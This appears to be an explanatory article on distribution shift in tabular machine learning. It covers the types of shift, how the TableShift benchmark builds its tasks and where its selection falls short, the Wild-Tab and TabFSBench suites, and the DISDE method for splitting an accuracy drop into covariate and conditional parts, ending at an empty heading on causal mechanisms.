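# Distribution shift benchmarks for tabular data across states, hospitals and years

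## Tables, domains and the ways a distribution can change

Tabular data have one row per person, loan or hospital stay and one column per recorded fact. Census answers, credit files and many health records take this form. A predictive model for such data estimates one column, the outcome (y), from other columns, the features (x). Organisations often train a model on rows from one place or period and use it in another, where it can be less accurate. Distribution shift benchmarks measure this drop in accuracy on public data by training models on some states, patient groups or years and testing them on others.

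Many of the test cases come from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built a set of prediction tasks from its public records. One task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each row describes a worker over 16 using ten features, including age, sex and race, and the 2018 file has 1,664,500 rows. The data cover the fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, so this task yields 255 datasets. A researcher can train a model on Texas in 2015 and test it on Michigan in 2017, an example given in *ShapShift* (2026).

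*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) includes a hospital dataset with records of diabetic patients at 130 US medical facilities between 1999 and 2008. Its more than fifty features include age, time in hospital, laboratory tests and medication. The outcome is whether the patient returns to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The training rows are patients who arrived by any of twenty routes, such as a physician's referral, and the test rows are patients who arrived through the emergency room.

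A distribution here is how often each combination of features and outcome occurs in the population the rows are drawn from. The training rows come from the source distribution, and the model is later used on the target distribution. Papers also call these in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). A domain is a group of rows that share one value of a recorded variable, such as a state, hospital, insurance type, year or admission route. The source and target can each be one domain or a weighted mixture of several. In the readmission task, the source is a mixture of twenty domains and the target is a single domain that is not among them.

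### Ordinary training and boosted trees

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on the source rows. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, formalize this for classification. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so the average loss over the whole distribution is the probability of a mistake. Nobody has the whole distribution, so the learner minimizes the average loss over the training rows instead, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). In practice the software often minimizes a smoother loss that penalizes confident wrong probabilities. The procedure doesn't use the target at all. A low error on unseen source rows is therefore evidence about further source rows, but it is evidence about the target only under some assumption about what the source and target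 have in common.

The standard models for tables are gradient-boosted decision trees (boosted trees), commonly built with XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions (is this person over 40? does she work more than 35 hours a week?) and gives the same prediction to every row that ends up in the same place. Boosting starts with one constant prediction for everybody, typically based on the base rate, and fits a small tree to the errors on the training rows. It adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction, which makes the errors somewhat smaller, then fits the next tree to the errors that remain. After hundreds of rounds, the sum of these small trees can capture thresholds and interactions between features that no single small tree could. The method is called "gradient" boosting because the errors give the direction in which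 changing each prediction would most quickly reduce the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. On the nationwide income task for 2018, Ding and colleagues reported 63.1% accuracy for always guessing the more common answer, 77.1% for logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) and 79.7% for boosted trees.

### Covariate, conditional and label shift

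Write p(x,y) for the source distribution and q(x,y) for the target. Any joint distribution of features and outcome factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The factor p(x) describes who is in the data, and p(y|x) gives the chance of each outcome among people with the same recorded features. In the other factorization, p(y) is the base rate of the outcome, and p(x|y) describes the features of people with a given outcome.

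Covariate shift, or X-shift, is a change in p(x). For example, the target may have more old people or fewer factory workers. Conditional shift, also called Y|X-shift or concept shift, is a change in p(y|x), so people with identical entries in the table have different chances of the outcome in the source and target. Label shift is a change in p(y), whatever the cause.

All three terms have narrower uses, and the literature has never used them consistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for cases in which p(y|x) stays the same, and they cite an earlier paper that defined it by a change in p(y|x), nearly the reverse. The narrow sense matters more for label shift because correction methods depend on it. Strict label shift requires p(x|y) to stay fixed while p(y) changes. Gardner and colleagues use the loose sense and concede in a footnote that this is a slight abuse of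 the term.

The strict sense comes from problems such as diagnosis, where the outcome causes the features. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and still in use in January, when it flags 5% of them. The disease looks the same on an X-ray in both months, so p(x|y) has not moved. But p(y|x) has. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray rise by the same factor as the odds in the population. If the true rate went from 0.1% to 5%, that factor would be about 53. So a strict label shift is, from the side of someone predicting y from x, also a conditional shift. (There is a degenerate exception, which *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out: if the features fix the outcome with certainty, strict label shift and strict covariate shift can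 both hold.)

It would therefore be a mistake to treat label shift as a third cause alongside the other two. The base rate is an average over the people in the data:

p(y) = Σ p(x) p(y|x), summed over all values of x

The base rate p(y) can change only if p(x) or p(y|x) changes, so a change in the base rate indicates a covariate shift, a conditional shift or both. A stable base rate doesn't rule out either shift, since their effects on p(y) can cancel.

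*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) measures each change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The total divergence between target and source equals the X part plus the Y|X part, and it also equals the Y part plus the X|Y part. Because these are two decompositions of the same change, adding a "label" portion to a covariate portion and a conditional portion counts some of the change twice.

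Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought simultaneous change in p(x) and p(y|x) was rarer than shifts in which only one factor changes, and they considered it impossible to solve. Benchmark builders have since come to see simultaneous change as common. Gardner and colleagues describe almost all real shifts as an unknown mixture of all three forms.

### The same totals from different causes

Readers can learn little from the base rate and accuracy alone, as an invented example shows. Suppose the only feature is group membership. In the source, group A makes up 75% of people and group B 25%. The outcome rate is 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B. The best rule predicts 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B. The base rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30%, and the accuracy is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 75%.

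If the groups swap shares and nothing else changes, the result is a pure covariate shift. The base rate becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 50%, and accuracy drops to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 65%. If instead the shares stay as they were and the outcome rates rise to 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, the result is a pure conditional shift. The base rate is also 50%, and accuracy is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 65%.

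| Distribution | Shares of A and B | Outcome rates in A and B | Base rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 75%, 25% | 0.20, 0.60 | 30% | 75% |
| Target, shares swapped | 25%, 75% | 0.20, 0.60 | 50% | 65% |
| Target, outcome rates raised | 75%, 25% | 0.40, 0.80 | 50% | 65% |
| Target, strict label shift | 68%, 32% | 0.37, 0.78 | 50% | 68% |

The two totals alone are not enough to distinguish a changed population from a changed relation between group and outcome. The last row shows a strict label shift to the same base rate, which keeps the make-up of each outcome class at its source values. This shift requires changes in both the group shares and the outcome rate within each group.

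Swapping the shares gives a total divergence of 0.55 (in natural-log units), all in the X part, while raising the rates gives 0.10, all in the Y|X part. Both changes reduce accuracy by ten points, even though the second divergence is much smaller. If we instead split the raised-rates divergence into Y and X|Y parts, 0.09 of the 0.10 falls in the Y part, so this pure conditional shift looks almost exactly like a strict label shift.

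In both 65% targets, predicting 0 in A and 1 in B is still the best rule that uses group alone. Accuracy falls because people's outcomes are harder to guess. A model that reports probabilities of 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B remains right after the swap, but after the rise its probabilities are 0.2 too low for everybody, which matters a good deal if a clinic or lender acts on them.

The causes also need different remedies. Under covariate shift, a modeller can reweight the source rows to resemble the target, here by giving each A row a weight of 1/3 and each B row a weight of 3. Under the conditional shift, these weights all equal 1, so reweighting has no effect.

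Not everyone can check which of the two cases they have. Counting the As and Bs in the target's features is enough to detect the swap, but detecting the rise in outcome rates requires target outcomes, which may not have been collected yet. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tests this by injecting shifts and running a monitor that uses only unlabelled features. Conditional shifts that severely reduced accuracy left the monitor at its no-shift baseline, while changes in the base rate that barely affected accuracy triggered it wherever they altered p(x). The one visible exception arose because the sampling had slightly changed the features as a side effect.

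### Unrecorded variables

A general reason to expect conditional shift in tables is that they record only some of the factors that affect outcomes such as income or illness. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the WhyShift testbed, gives the example of a disease whose prevalence depends on lifestyle and socioeconomic status. If the records omit these factors and their distribution differs between places, patients with the same entries will have different risks in different places.

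Call the unrecorded variable c. Then

p(y|x) = Σ p(c|x) p(y|x,c), summed over all values of c

and p(y|x) changes whenever p(c|x) does, even if p(y|x,c) is the same everywhere. The raised-rates target above could arise in just this way. Let c mark people who live near a large employer. In group A the outcome rate is 0.1 without the employer and 0.5 with it; in group B it is 0.5 and 0.9. If a quarter of each group lives near such an employer in the source, the rates come out at 0.2 and 0.6. If three quarters do in the target, they come out at 0.4 and 0.8. Nothing about how a person's circumstances produce the outcome has changed. Had the table included a column for c, the same shift would have been a covariate shift. Whether a shift is covariate or conditional is thus partly a fact about the columns and not only about the world.

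Public policy is another candidate for c. US states manage food stamp programmes, and Gardner and colleagues note that rules and eligibility differ between states, so two households with identical census answers may differ in whether they receive the benefit. Between years, the missing variable can be the price level, since the income task keeps its threshold at $50,000 throughout.

Liu and colleagues expect strong conditional shift in images and text only when the labels are very noisy, because a photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, and people in different places tend to give it the same label. Tables contain less of the information needed for prediction, even before any shift. Ding and colleagues think that the best possible classifier on their census tasks would almost certainly still make many errors, because people with the same recorded answers have different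 outcomes. Unrecorded variables can account for those differences.

Liu and colleagues conjecture that conditional shift is common in tables because features are missing. An observed change in p(y|x) does not by itself confirm this, since the process that generates the outcome may differ between the two places. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) shows formally that a conditional shift can be interpreted as a change in that process when the analysis adjusts for the variables relevant to it. If those variables are missing from the table, either a different process or a different mix of unrecorded circumstances can produce the same data.

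## How TableShift builds fifteen tests from public records

To build a distribution shift test from census or hospital files, researchers must choose which rows to train on (the source) and which to hold back (the target), and the measured loss depends a good deal on that choice. Gardner and colleagues made this choice for each of TableShift's fifteen tasks, which come from finance, education, public policy, healthcare and voting. They also published a Python library that builds each task from the public files.

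### From raw files to a yes-or-no outcome

To qualify for TableShift, a dataset had to be public and documented, and it had to contain real rather than simulated records. It needed at least 1,000 rows, at least three features, a mixture of feature types and a binary outcome. The accuracy of well-tuned boosted trees also had to differ by a statistically significant amount between source and target, and this condition matters most for what the suite can show.

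The library builds its task on sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) from more than 40,000 files, and its task on lead in children's blood from nearly 100. It also converts categories into numbers, for example by giving each category its own column of zeros and ones. The readmission records start with a little over fifty features, but *LimiX* (2025), a paper on a pretrained tabular model, lists 183 for the same task, presumably because of this conversion.

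Some outcomes are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person voted. For others, Gardner and colleagues had to choose a threshold. Their income task is to predict whether a worker earns at least $56,000, which they give as the median. Ding and colleagues had used $50,000. For blood lead, Gardner and colleagues used 3.5 micrograms per decilitre, the reference value of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

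The TableShift paper's summary table wrongly describes one task as predicting intensive care unit (ICU) stays of three hours or more. The correct threshold must be more than three days, as in the paper's detailed description, because the dataset includes only stays of at least 12 hours, and a three-hour threshold would give every patient the same outcome.

### Splitting and tuning

Gardner and colleagues then chose a domain variable for each test. When earlier research suggested an obvious split, they tried it and kept it if tuned boosted trees showed a performance gap of at least 1%. When several values could plausibly serve as the target domain, they held out each value in turn, trained on the rest and kept the split with the largest gap. They kept searching until they found a realistic split that also lowered performance.

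They then divided the source rows into training, validation and test sets, at roughly 80, 10 and 10%, and the target rows into a small validation set and a large test set. The row counts for two of the tasks show the pattern:

| Set | Food stamps | Readmission | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source training | 629,018 | 34,288 | Fitting the model |
| Source validation | 78,627 | 4,286 | Choosing its settings |
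| Source test | 78,628 | 4,287 | Source accuracy |
| Target validation | 5,431 | 5,664 | None in the main comparison |
| Target test | 48,878 | 50,968 | Target accuracy |

A search program tunes a model by proposing a combination of settings (such as tree depth for boosted trees), fitting the model to the training rows and recording its accuracy on the source validation rows. After 100 trials, the researchers keep the model with the best source validation accuracy and measure it on both test sets. They don't use the target validation rows, because choosing settings on them would adapt the model to the target, and they assume that the developer knows nothing about the target, not even its unlabelled features.

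The score is the shift gap:

Δ_Acc = Acc(f, target) − Acc(f, source)

Here f is the trained model and Acc is the share of rows it predicts correctly. Both accuracies come from rows the model did not see in training, so the gap excludes the usual drop in accuracy from training rows to new rows from the same population. A gap of −5 points means five fewer correct predictions per hundred people. The gap doesn't measure how well a model trained on the target would have done. The target may be harder to predict, as in the invented example above, where the best available rule lost ten points.

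### Food stamps and hospital readmission

The food stamps task uses ACS answers from low-income adults (the cut-off is $30,000) aged 18 to 62 with at least one child in the household. The model predicts whether the household received food stamps in the past year. The survey file divides the country into ten regions, counting Puerto Rico as one. Gardner and colleagues train on nine and hold out East South Central (Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee). The split imitates a study that recruits people in some regions and produces a screening tool for use in another.

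A tuned XGBoost model correctly classifies 84.4% of the source test rows and 82.0% of the target test rows, a drop of 2.39 points. Food stamp recipients make up 19.1% of the source test set and 22.0% of the target, so predicting "no" for everyone would be 80.9% accurate in the source and 78.0% in the target. The model beats that baseline by 3.5 points in the source and 4.0 in the target, so by this measure the features did not become less useful even though accuracy fell.

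The readmission task includes only hospital stays of 1 to 14 days in which the patient had laboratory tests and received medication. Gardner and colleagues tried various admission sources as the target domain before settling on the emergency room. They suggest that a hospital might add a new admission route after training, or might have been unable to collect data from emergency patients. Neither seems likely here, since 57% of the stays in the task came through the emergency room, and few developers would lack data on the route by which most of their patients arrive.

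The tuned LightGBM model scores 65.8% on the source and 59.8% on the target, a gap of −5.94 points before rounding. The gap depends on the model as well as the data. An example in the project's README, which the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces on its *TableShift* page, fits boosted trees from another library with default settings. That model scores 65.5% on the source and 61.9% on the target, so its gap is −3.6 points and it is more accurate on the target than the tuned model.

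TableShift's readmission label may include returns after 30 days, although Gardner and colleagues define it by the 30-day limit. In the test sets, 42% of source rows and 49% of target rows count as readmissions, which is high for returns within 30 days. The raw records separate returns within 30 days, later returns and no return, according to the *Diabetes 130-Hospitals Dataset* page in the documentation of Fairlearn, a software library for fairness research.

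### The fifteen tasks

The table gives the gap for a tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model, whichever had the higher validation accuracy. The fourth column shows whether the training rows contain several domains or only one. Domain generalization methods learn by comparing labelled training domains, so they need at least two.

| Outcome | Data source | Split variable and target | Training domains | Shift gap (points) |
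|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct | ASSISTments online tutoring platform | School: ten schools | Several | −34.49 |
| Repayment of a home equity line of credit (HELOC) | Credit bureau data from FICO | Outside risk estimate, cut at 63 | One | −22.58 |
| Public health insurance | ACS | Disability: disabled people | One | −14.46 |
| Low college completion rate | College Scorecard, US Department of Education | Institution type: selected types | Several | −11.16 |
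| Death in hospital after ICU admission | MIMIC-III, records of one Boston hospital | Insurance: Medicare and Medicaid | Several | −6.30 |
| Sepsis within six hours | PhysioNet, ICU records of two hospitals | Time in ICU: over 47 hours | One | −6.05 |
| Hospital readmission | Records of 130 US facilities | Admission source: emergency room | Several | −5.94 |
| Raised blood lead in children | CDC health and nutrition survey (NHANES) | Poverty: poorest households | One | −5.12 |
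| Diabetes | CDC telephone survey (BRFSS) | Race: all but white non-Hispanic people | Several | −4.48 |
| Hypertension, age 50 and over | CDC telephone survey (BRFSS) | Body mass index: overweight or obese | One | −4.36 |
| ICU stay over three days | MIMIC-III | Insurance: Medicare | Several | −3.39 |
| Voted in presidential election | American National Election Studies | Region: South | Several | −2.58 |
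| Food stamps | ACS | Region: East South Central | Several | −2.39 |
| Unemployment | ACS | Education: no high school diploma | Several | −1.28 |
| Income of $56,000 or more | ACS | Region: New England | Several | −1.25 |

By this count, ten tasks have several training domains and five have one. Diabetes may not belong among the ten, because Gardner and colleagues describe its training rows as white non-Hispanic respondents only, and *LimiX* lists a single training domain for it. The two papers disagree about readmission (20 training domains against 15) and ASSISTments (about 700 schools against 386), although their training row counts match exactly.

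Some of the gaps are much less certain than their two decimal places imply. The voting gap, with a standard error of 1.6 points, is less than two standard errors from zero, so it would fail the usual 5% significance test despite the rule for admitting tasks. The ASSISTments gap is far too large to be sampling noise of this kind, but it was measured on 1,906 answers from ten schools. Its standard error of 1.1 points treats those answers as independent, so it is a poor guide to how the loss would vary with a different ten schools.

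### What the selection leaves out

Every task in the table shows a loss, and the median is about five points. Gardner and colleagues admitted a task only after finding a gap, and for some tasks they picked the worst of several splits, so the median doesn't measure the typical loss from moving a tabular model. Readers also can't tell from the suite how common such gaps are, because it leaves out the splits without one.

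For example, the sepsis task uses records from two hospitals. The researchers first split the records by hospital, but tuned boosted trees showed no gap. They then split them by how long a patient had been in the ICU, training on stays of up to 47 hours and testing on longer ones, and found the −6.05-point gap in the table.

The selection could also affect comparisons between methods. The researchers chose splits on which boosted trees did badly, so the suite is, if anything, biased against boosted trees. Other methods still generally fail to beat them, and this is harder to attribute to the choice of tasks.

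None of the clinical tasks splits on hospital, and no task in the suite splits on calendar year. The two ICU tasks use data from a single Boston hospital and split on insurance, while the readmission task splits on how patients arrived at the hospital. Gardner and colleagues point out that voting models always face a new election with changed politics and demographics, but their voting task holds out the South. The suite therefore provides evidence about shifts between regions of the United States, but almost none about moving a model to a new hospital or a later year, which developers often worry about.

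Several of the split variables are personal traits closely tied to the outcome. In the source test set, 22% of people have public insurance, compared with 64% in the target test set, where everyone has a disability. Hypertension affects 40% of the lighter group and 58% of the heavier group. No method can learn how disability affects insurance coverage from training data that includes no disabled people. These splits imitate a real problem, since surveys and medical studies often underrepresent these groups. But a developer who knew that a tool was meant for disabled people would be unlikely to train it on a sample that excluded them.

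A changed base rate can also produce a shift gap without any help from the model. Raised blood lead affects 2.9% of children in the source test set and 8.0% in the target. A rule that answers "no" for every child would score 97.1% and 92.0%, which gives a gap of −5.1 points. The tuned boosted trees have a gap of −5.12. On this task the benchmark is measuring the difference in how common raised lead is, and a screening programme would learn nothing from the score about whether the model finds the affected children. (Across the suite, larger changes in the base rate go with larger gaps.)

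### Access and upkeep

TableShift's library fetches eleven of the fifteen datasets from public sources and does not host any of the data itself. The voting, HELOC and two ICU datasets require credentialed access, so users may have to sign a data use agreement and store the files themselves. The developers recommend running everything in a prebuilt Docker image (a packaged software environment), because the models depend on a complicated set of packages.

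Development of TableShift seems to have stopped. Ecosyste.ms recorded the last code change on 6 June 2024, and in April 2025 it listed eleven open issues, though the owners had not archived the repository. The README links the ASSISTments task to a file from the 2009–2010 school year, but the paper describes data from 2012–2013.

Researchers still use TableShift, but not always the same version. The original voting task has 8,280 rows, of which 4,159 are for training. The training set has 34,796 rows in LimiX and 37,548 in both *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and *Test-Time Augmentation for Tabular-to-Image Classifiers under Distribution Shifts* (2026). Voting scores may therefore not be comparable across these papers. HELOC still has its original 2,220 training rows in the two 2026 papers.

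### Numerical outcomes and missing columns

TableShift covers only yes-or-no outcomes. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) offers three regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity. Two concern the power that cargo ships use, one with real sensor readings and the other with synthetic ones, and the third concerns air temperature. *Wild-Tab* splits the ship data by time and wind speed, and the temperature data by time and climate type. It scores models by mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and true values.

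An ordinary neural network's error is larger under unfamiliar conditions, by 6.6% on the synthetic ship data, 28.6% on temperature and 58.3% on the real ship data. Kolesnikov compared ordinary training with nine methods designed for such shifts and found that none was significantly better. On the real ship data, the best of them had an average error of 1,531 kilowatts, against 1,576 for ordinary training, but ordinary training's results varied by 133 kilowatts between runs. He chose each method's settings using validation rows from outside the training conditions, which is a more generous rule than TableShift's.

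Both suites keep the same columns in source and target. In practice, a column may be missing because a sensor failed or a clinic didn't run a particular test. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) study this on twelve datasets by removing columns at test time and filling each gap with the column's training average, or its most common value if it holds categories. They also define the opposite case, in which new columns appear, but do not test it, because a conventional model ignores columns it was not trained on.

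The loss grew roughly in line with how strongly the removed columns correlated with the outcome (the correlation between the two was 0.74). Boosted trees lost more accuracy than most models. With 40% of the columns removed, LightGBM lost 19% of its original accuracy on the binary tasks, compared with 6% for a plain neural network. CatBoost lost 10.5% but still ranked fourth of 24 models because its original accuracy was so high.

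## How an accuracy drop is split into covariate and conditional parts

A shift gap measures how much performance a model loses, but doesn't identify the cause. An analyst who has outcomes from both source and target can distinguish covariate shift from conditional shift and, when both occur, estimate how much of the loss is associated with each. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023; later published in *Operations Research*) presents one method for this, Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE). It is designed for people who have a trained model and enough labelled target rows to test it, but too few to train a new one.

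### The shared distribution

For a fixed model, let R_P(x) be the expected loss among source people with features x, and R_Q(x) the expected loss among target people with the same features. If each mistake has a loss of 1, these are error rates. R_P(x) and R_Q(x) can differ only if p(y|x) differs between source and target at that x.

The source error is the average of R_P over the source's mix of people, and the target error is the average of R_Q over the target's mix. To separate the two changes, the analyst must compare R_P and R_Q over the same mix of people. This is possible only where source and target overlap, because R_P(x) is undefined for people who never occur in the source. For example, if the source includes nobody over 25, its data can't show how often the model would have been wrong about 40-year-olds there.

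Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution over the features:

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The sign ∝ means that the values are scaled to add up to 1. The shared density s(x) is high for kinds of people who are common in both populations and zero for kinds missing from either. When a kind of person is much more common in one population than in the other, s(x) is roughly proportional to the smaller of the two densities.

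With E_P, E_S and E_Q for averages over the source, shared and target mixes, the rise in loss splits into three terms:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms always sum to the total. With the 0-or-1 loss, the total is the negative of the shift gap.

The middle term is the conditional part, in which the mix of people stays the same and only their outcomes change. When it is large, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting target outcomes or looking for additional features. The first and last terms are the covariate parts. The first is large when the target has more of the people on whom the model already did badly in the source, and Cai and colleagues then suggest reweighting the source rows. The last is large when the model does badly on people who are common in the target but rare or absent in the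 source, and new data on those people may be needed.

### A worked example

Suppose group A makes up 75% of the source and 25% of the target, and group B makes up the rest. The model's error rate rises from 0.10 in the source to 0.20 in the target for group A, and from 0.30 to 0.40 for group B. For both groups, p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)) is 0.1875, so each makes up half of the shared distribution.

| Average | Shares of A and B | Error rates in A and B | Result |
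|---|---|---|---|
| E_P[R_P] | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.15 |
| E_S[R_P] | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.20 |
| E_S[R_Q] | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30 |
| E_Q[R_Q] | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.35 |

The error rises from 0.15 to 0.35, in steps of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.05 between rows. Half of this increase is due to conditional shift and half to covariate shift.

The choice of reference mix makes no difference to the conditional term here, because the error rate rose by 0.10 in both groups. Now let the target error rates be 0.10 in A and 0.50 in B. The model does as well as before on A and worse by 0.20 on B. The target error is 0.40, a rise of 0.25, and the size of the conditional part depends on how many Bs are in the reference mix:

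| Reference mix | Shares of A and B | Conditional part | Covariate part | Conditional share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Shared | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Target | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 60% |

All of these rows are correct. The source weights give how much the changed outcomes would have reduced accuracy in the original population, and the target weights give how much they reduce it among the people the model now serves. So the percentage of a loss attributed to the conditional part means little unless the reference mix is stated, and percentages from methods with different references are not comparable.

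### Estimating the weights

Nobody can draw a sample from the shared distribution, but an analyst can reweight the rows of the source and target to resemble one. For the source rows,

E_S[R_P] = E_P[loss × s(x)/p(x)]

and for the target rows the weight is s(x)/q(x). By the definition of s, the source weight is proportional to q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)). This is the probability that a person with features x came from the target, if the two populations had contributed equal numbers of people. A classifier can estimate it. The analyst pools the rows, labels the source rows 0 and the target rows 1, and trains the classifier to predict this label from the features alone.

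Real datasets seldom have equal numbers of rows, so the weights need a correction. Let α be the target's share of the pooled rows and π(x) the classifier's probability that a row is from the target. By Bayes' rule,

π(x) / (1 − π(x)) = α q(x) / ((1 − α) p(x))

Solving this for q(x)/p(x), substituting the result and dropping constant factors gives the weights:

w_P(x) = π(x) / ((1 − α) π(x) + α (1 − π(x))) for source rows

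w_Q(x) = (1 − π(x)) / ((1 − α) π(x) + α (1 − π(x))) for target rows

With 8,000 source rows and 2,000 target rows in the group shares above, α is 0.2. Group A has 6,000 source rows and 500 target rows, so π is 0.077. Group B has 2,000 source rows and 1,500 target rows, so π is 0.429. The source weights are 0.3125 for A and 0.9375 for B, and the target weights are 3.75 for A and 1.25 for B. The number of rows times the weight is 1,875 for each group in each dataset, so both reweighted datasets are half A and half B.

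The analyst then computes the weighted average of the row losses in each dataset. These two averages and the two ordinary ones are the four numbers that the decomposition needs. Because a classifier can memorize which dataset a row came from, Cai and colleagues fit it on some of the rows and apply it to the others, in rotation. They get standard errors by repeating the calculation on resampled data.

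### Tests on shifts with a known cause

Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had built, using 2018 census data to predict employment. In one test they left education out of the features, trained a model on West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where people tend to have more education. Accuracy fell from about 70% to 61%. The three terms were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 points, with standard errors of 0.66, 0.97 and 0.68, so the conditional term (6.29) made up about three quarters of the loss. A model retrained on West Virginia with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

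In another test, the source contained only people aged 25 or under and the target was the general population. Only the sampling by age differed, so the conditional term should have been zero. Its estimate was −0.01 points, and the last covariate term accounted for 17.21 of the 17.43 points lost. When the source instead had too many young people, the three terms were 2.03, 0.27 and 5.15 points.

These tests are good evidence that DISDE can separate covariate from conditional shift when the overlap and the features allow it. They are weaker evidence for the advice attached to the two covariate terms. In the milder age test, the last term was the larger of the two, so the advice would be to collect new data, but reweighting the existing rows raised target accuracy from 69% to 80%. In the stricter age test, the repair was to fit a model to new samples of all ages, which gave only 73% accuracy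 on the general population. Cai and colleagues accept that the division between the covariate terms can be somewhat arbitrary and suggest treating the two as similar in practice.

### Too little overlap

DISDE gives no valid answer if the source and target share no kinds of people. With a small overlap the formula still works, but the conditional term describes only a small part of the population. In the stricter age test, it covers only people aged 25 or under. If older people's outcomes had followed a different pattern in the target, the source data could not have shown this, and the resulting errors would have been counted in the last term. A large covariate part may therefore include conditional shift that the analyst could not observe.

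The shared density s can also be defined in other ways. Cai and colleagues tried the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which gave similar results. They also tried keeping everyone for whom the ratio of the two densities was above a threshold, but they advise against this because the results varied with the threshold. In the worked example, the smaller density is a third of the larger in both groups, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps everyone and a threshold of 0.4 leaves no shared population.

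### A poor classifier

The accuracy of the weights depends on the classifier used to compute them. Suppose the classifier cannot distinguish source from target rows and gives every row the same probability, α. All the weights are then equal, so reweighting changes neither the source nor the target. Both covariate terms are zero, and the whole loss appears conditional. In the first worked example, the conditional part would be 0.20 instead of 0.10. A classifier that misses some of the differences between source and target will also tend to overstate the conditional part, so it is worth checking the classifier when most of the loss appears conditional.

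Cai and colleagues recommend checking that the classifier's average probability matches the target's share of the rows. The useless classifier passes this check, and its probabilities are even well calibrated. It fails the balance check they also list, which requires source and target to have the same average for each feature after weighting.

An overfitted classifier finds too little overlap because it assigns most rows a probability near 0 or 1, and a few ambiguous rows then dominate the weighted averages. The theory behind the confidence intervals still requires a classifier slightly more flexible than the one that predicts best. Cai and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tune a classifier to this standard.

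### Dependence on the audited model

DISDE measures how much a shift lowers one particular model's accuracy, and the same shift may not lower another model's accuracy. In the earlier example, outcome rates rose from 0.2 to 0.4 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. The conditional term is a loss of 10 points for the rule that predicts 0 in A and 1 in B, a loss of 20 points for a rule that predicts 0 for everyone, and a gain of 20 points for a rule that predicts 1 for everyone.

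If the two groups had been the same size, the first rule would have lost 20 points on A and gained 20 on B. These changes would have cancelled, making its conditional term zero, so a zero doesn't show that p(y|x) stayed the same. A large conditional term doesn't show that retraining would help either, since with the original shares the first rule lost 10 points and was still the best one available.

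The split also depends on which features are used for the comparison. DISDE works with any set of variables in place of x, including the internal features that a neural network learns. Cai and colleagues used this to study two networks that classify land use in satellite images. The first, trained in the ordinary way, lost 7.4 points on newer images, none of them conditional. The second, trained to make its internal features look alike in source and target, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 were conditional. Making the features look alike had removed most of the covariate loss, but their relation to the outcome was no longer stable.

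The loss must also be an average over individual rows. Accuracy and squared error qualify, but the error of the worst-served subgroup doesn't.

### Target outcomes and omitted features

Estimating R_Q requires target outcomes, so an analyst with only the target's features can estimate only the first of the three terms. The number of labelled target rows limits the precision of the other two terms. In the Maryland test, the conditional term had a standard error of about one point, which is small compared with 6.29 but large enough to obscure many of the gaps in TableShift.

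The most serious limit is that a shift in a variable missing from the table can be counted as a conditional shift. In the same example, the unrecorded variable c was whether a person lived near a large employer, and more people did in the target. The shares of A and B did not change, so DISDE on the recorded features puts the whole rise in the first rule's error, from 0.25 to 0.35, in the conditional term.

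If the analyst gains a column for c and the model stays the same, the conditional term is zero, because the error rate within each combination of group and employer is the same in source and target. For A, it is 0.10 without the employer and 0.50 with it. For B, it is 0.50 without the employer and 0.10 with it. The average error over the shared distribution is 0.30, so each covariate term is 0.05. The loss is now attributed entirely to the covariate part, even though the model makes the same mistakes on the same people.

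An analyst who suspects that a relevant column is missing can add it, as in the Maryland test, and see whether the conditional term shrinks. The split also depends on the recorded features in the study by Liu and colleagues. They used DISDE, with XGBoost as both the model and the classifier, to measure how often accuracy drops between places are mainly conditional.

### Attribution to causal mechanisms

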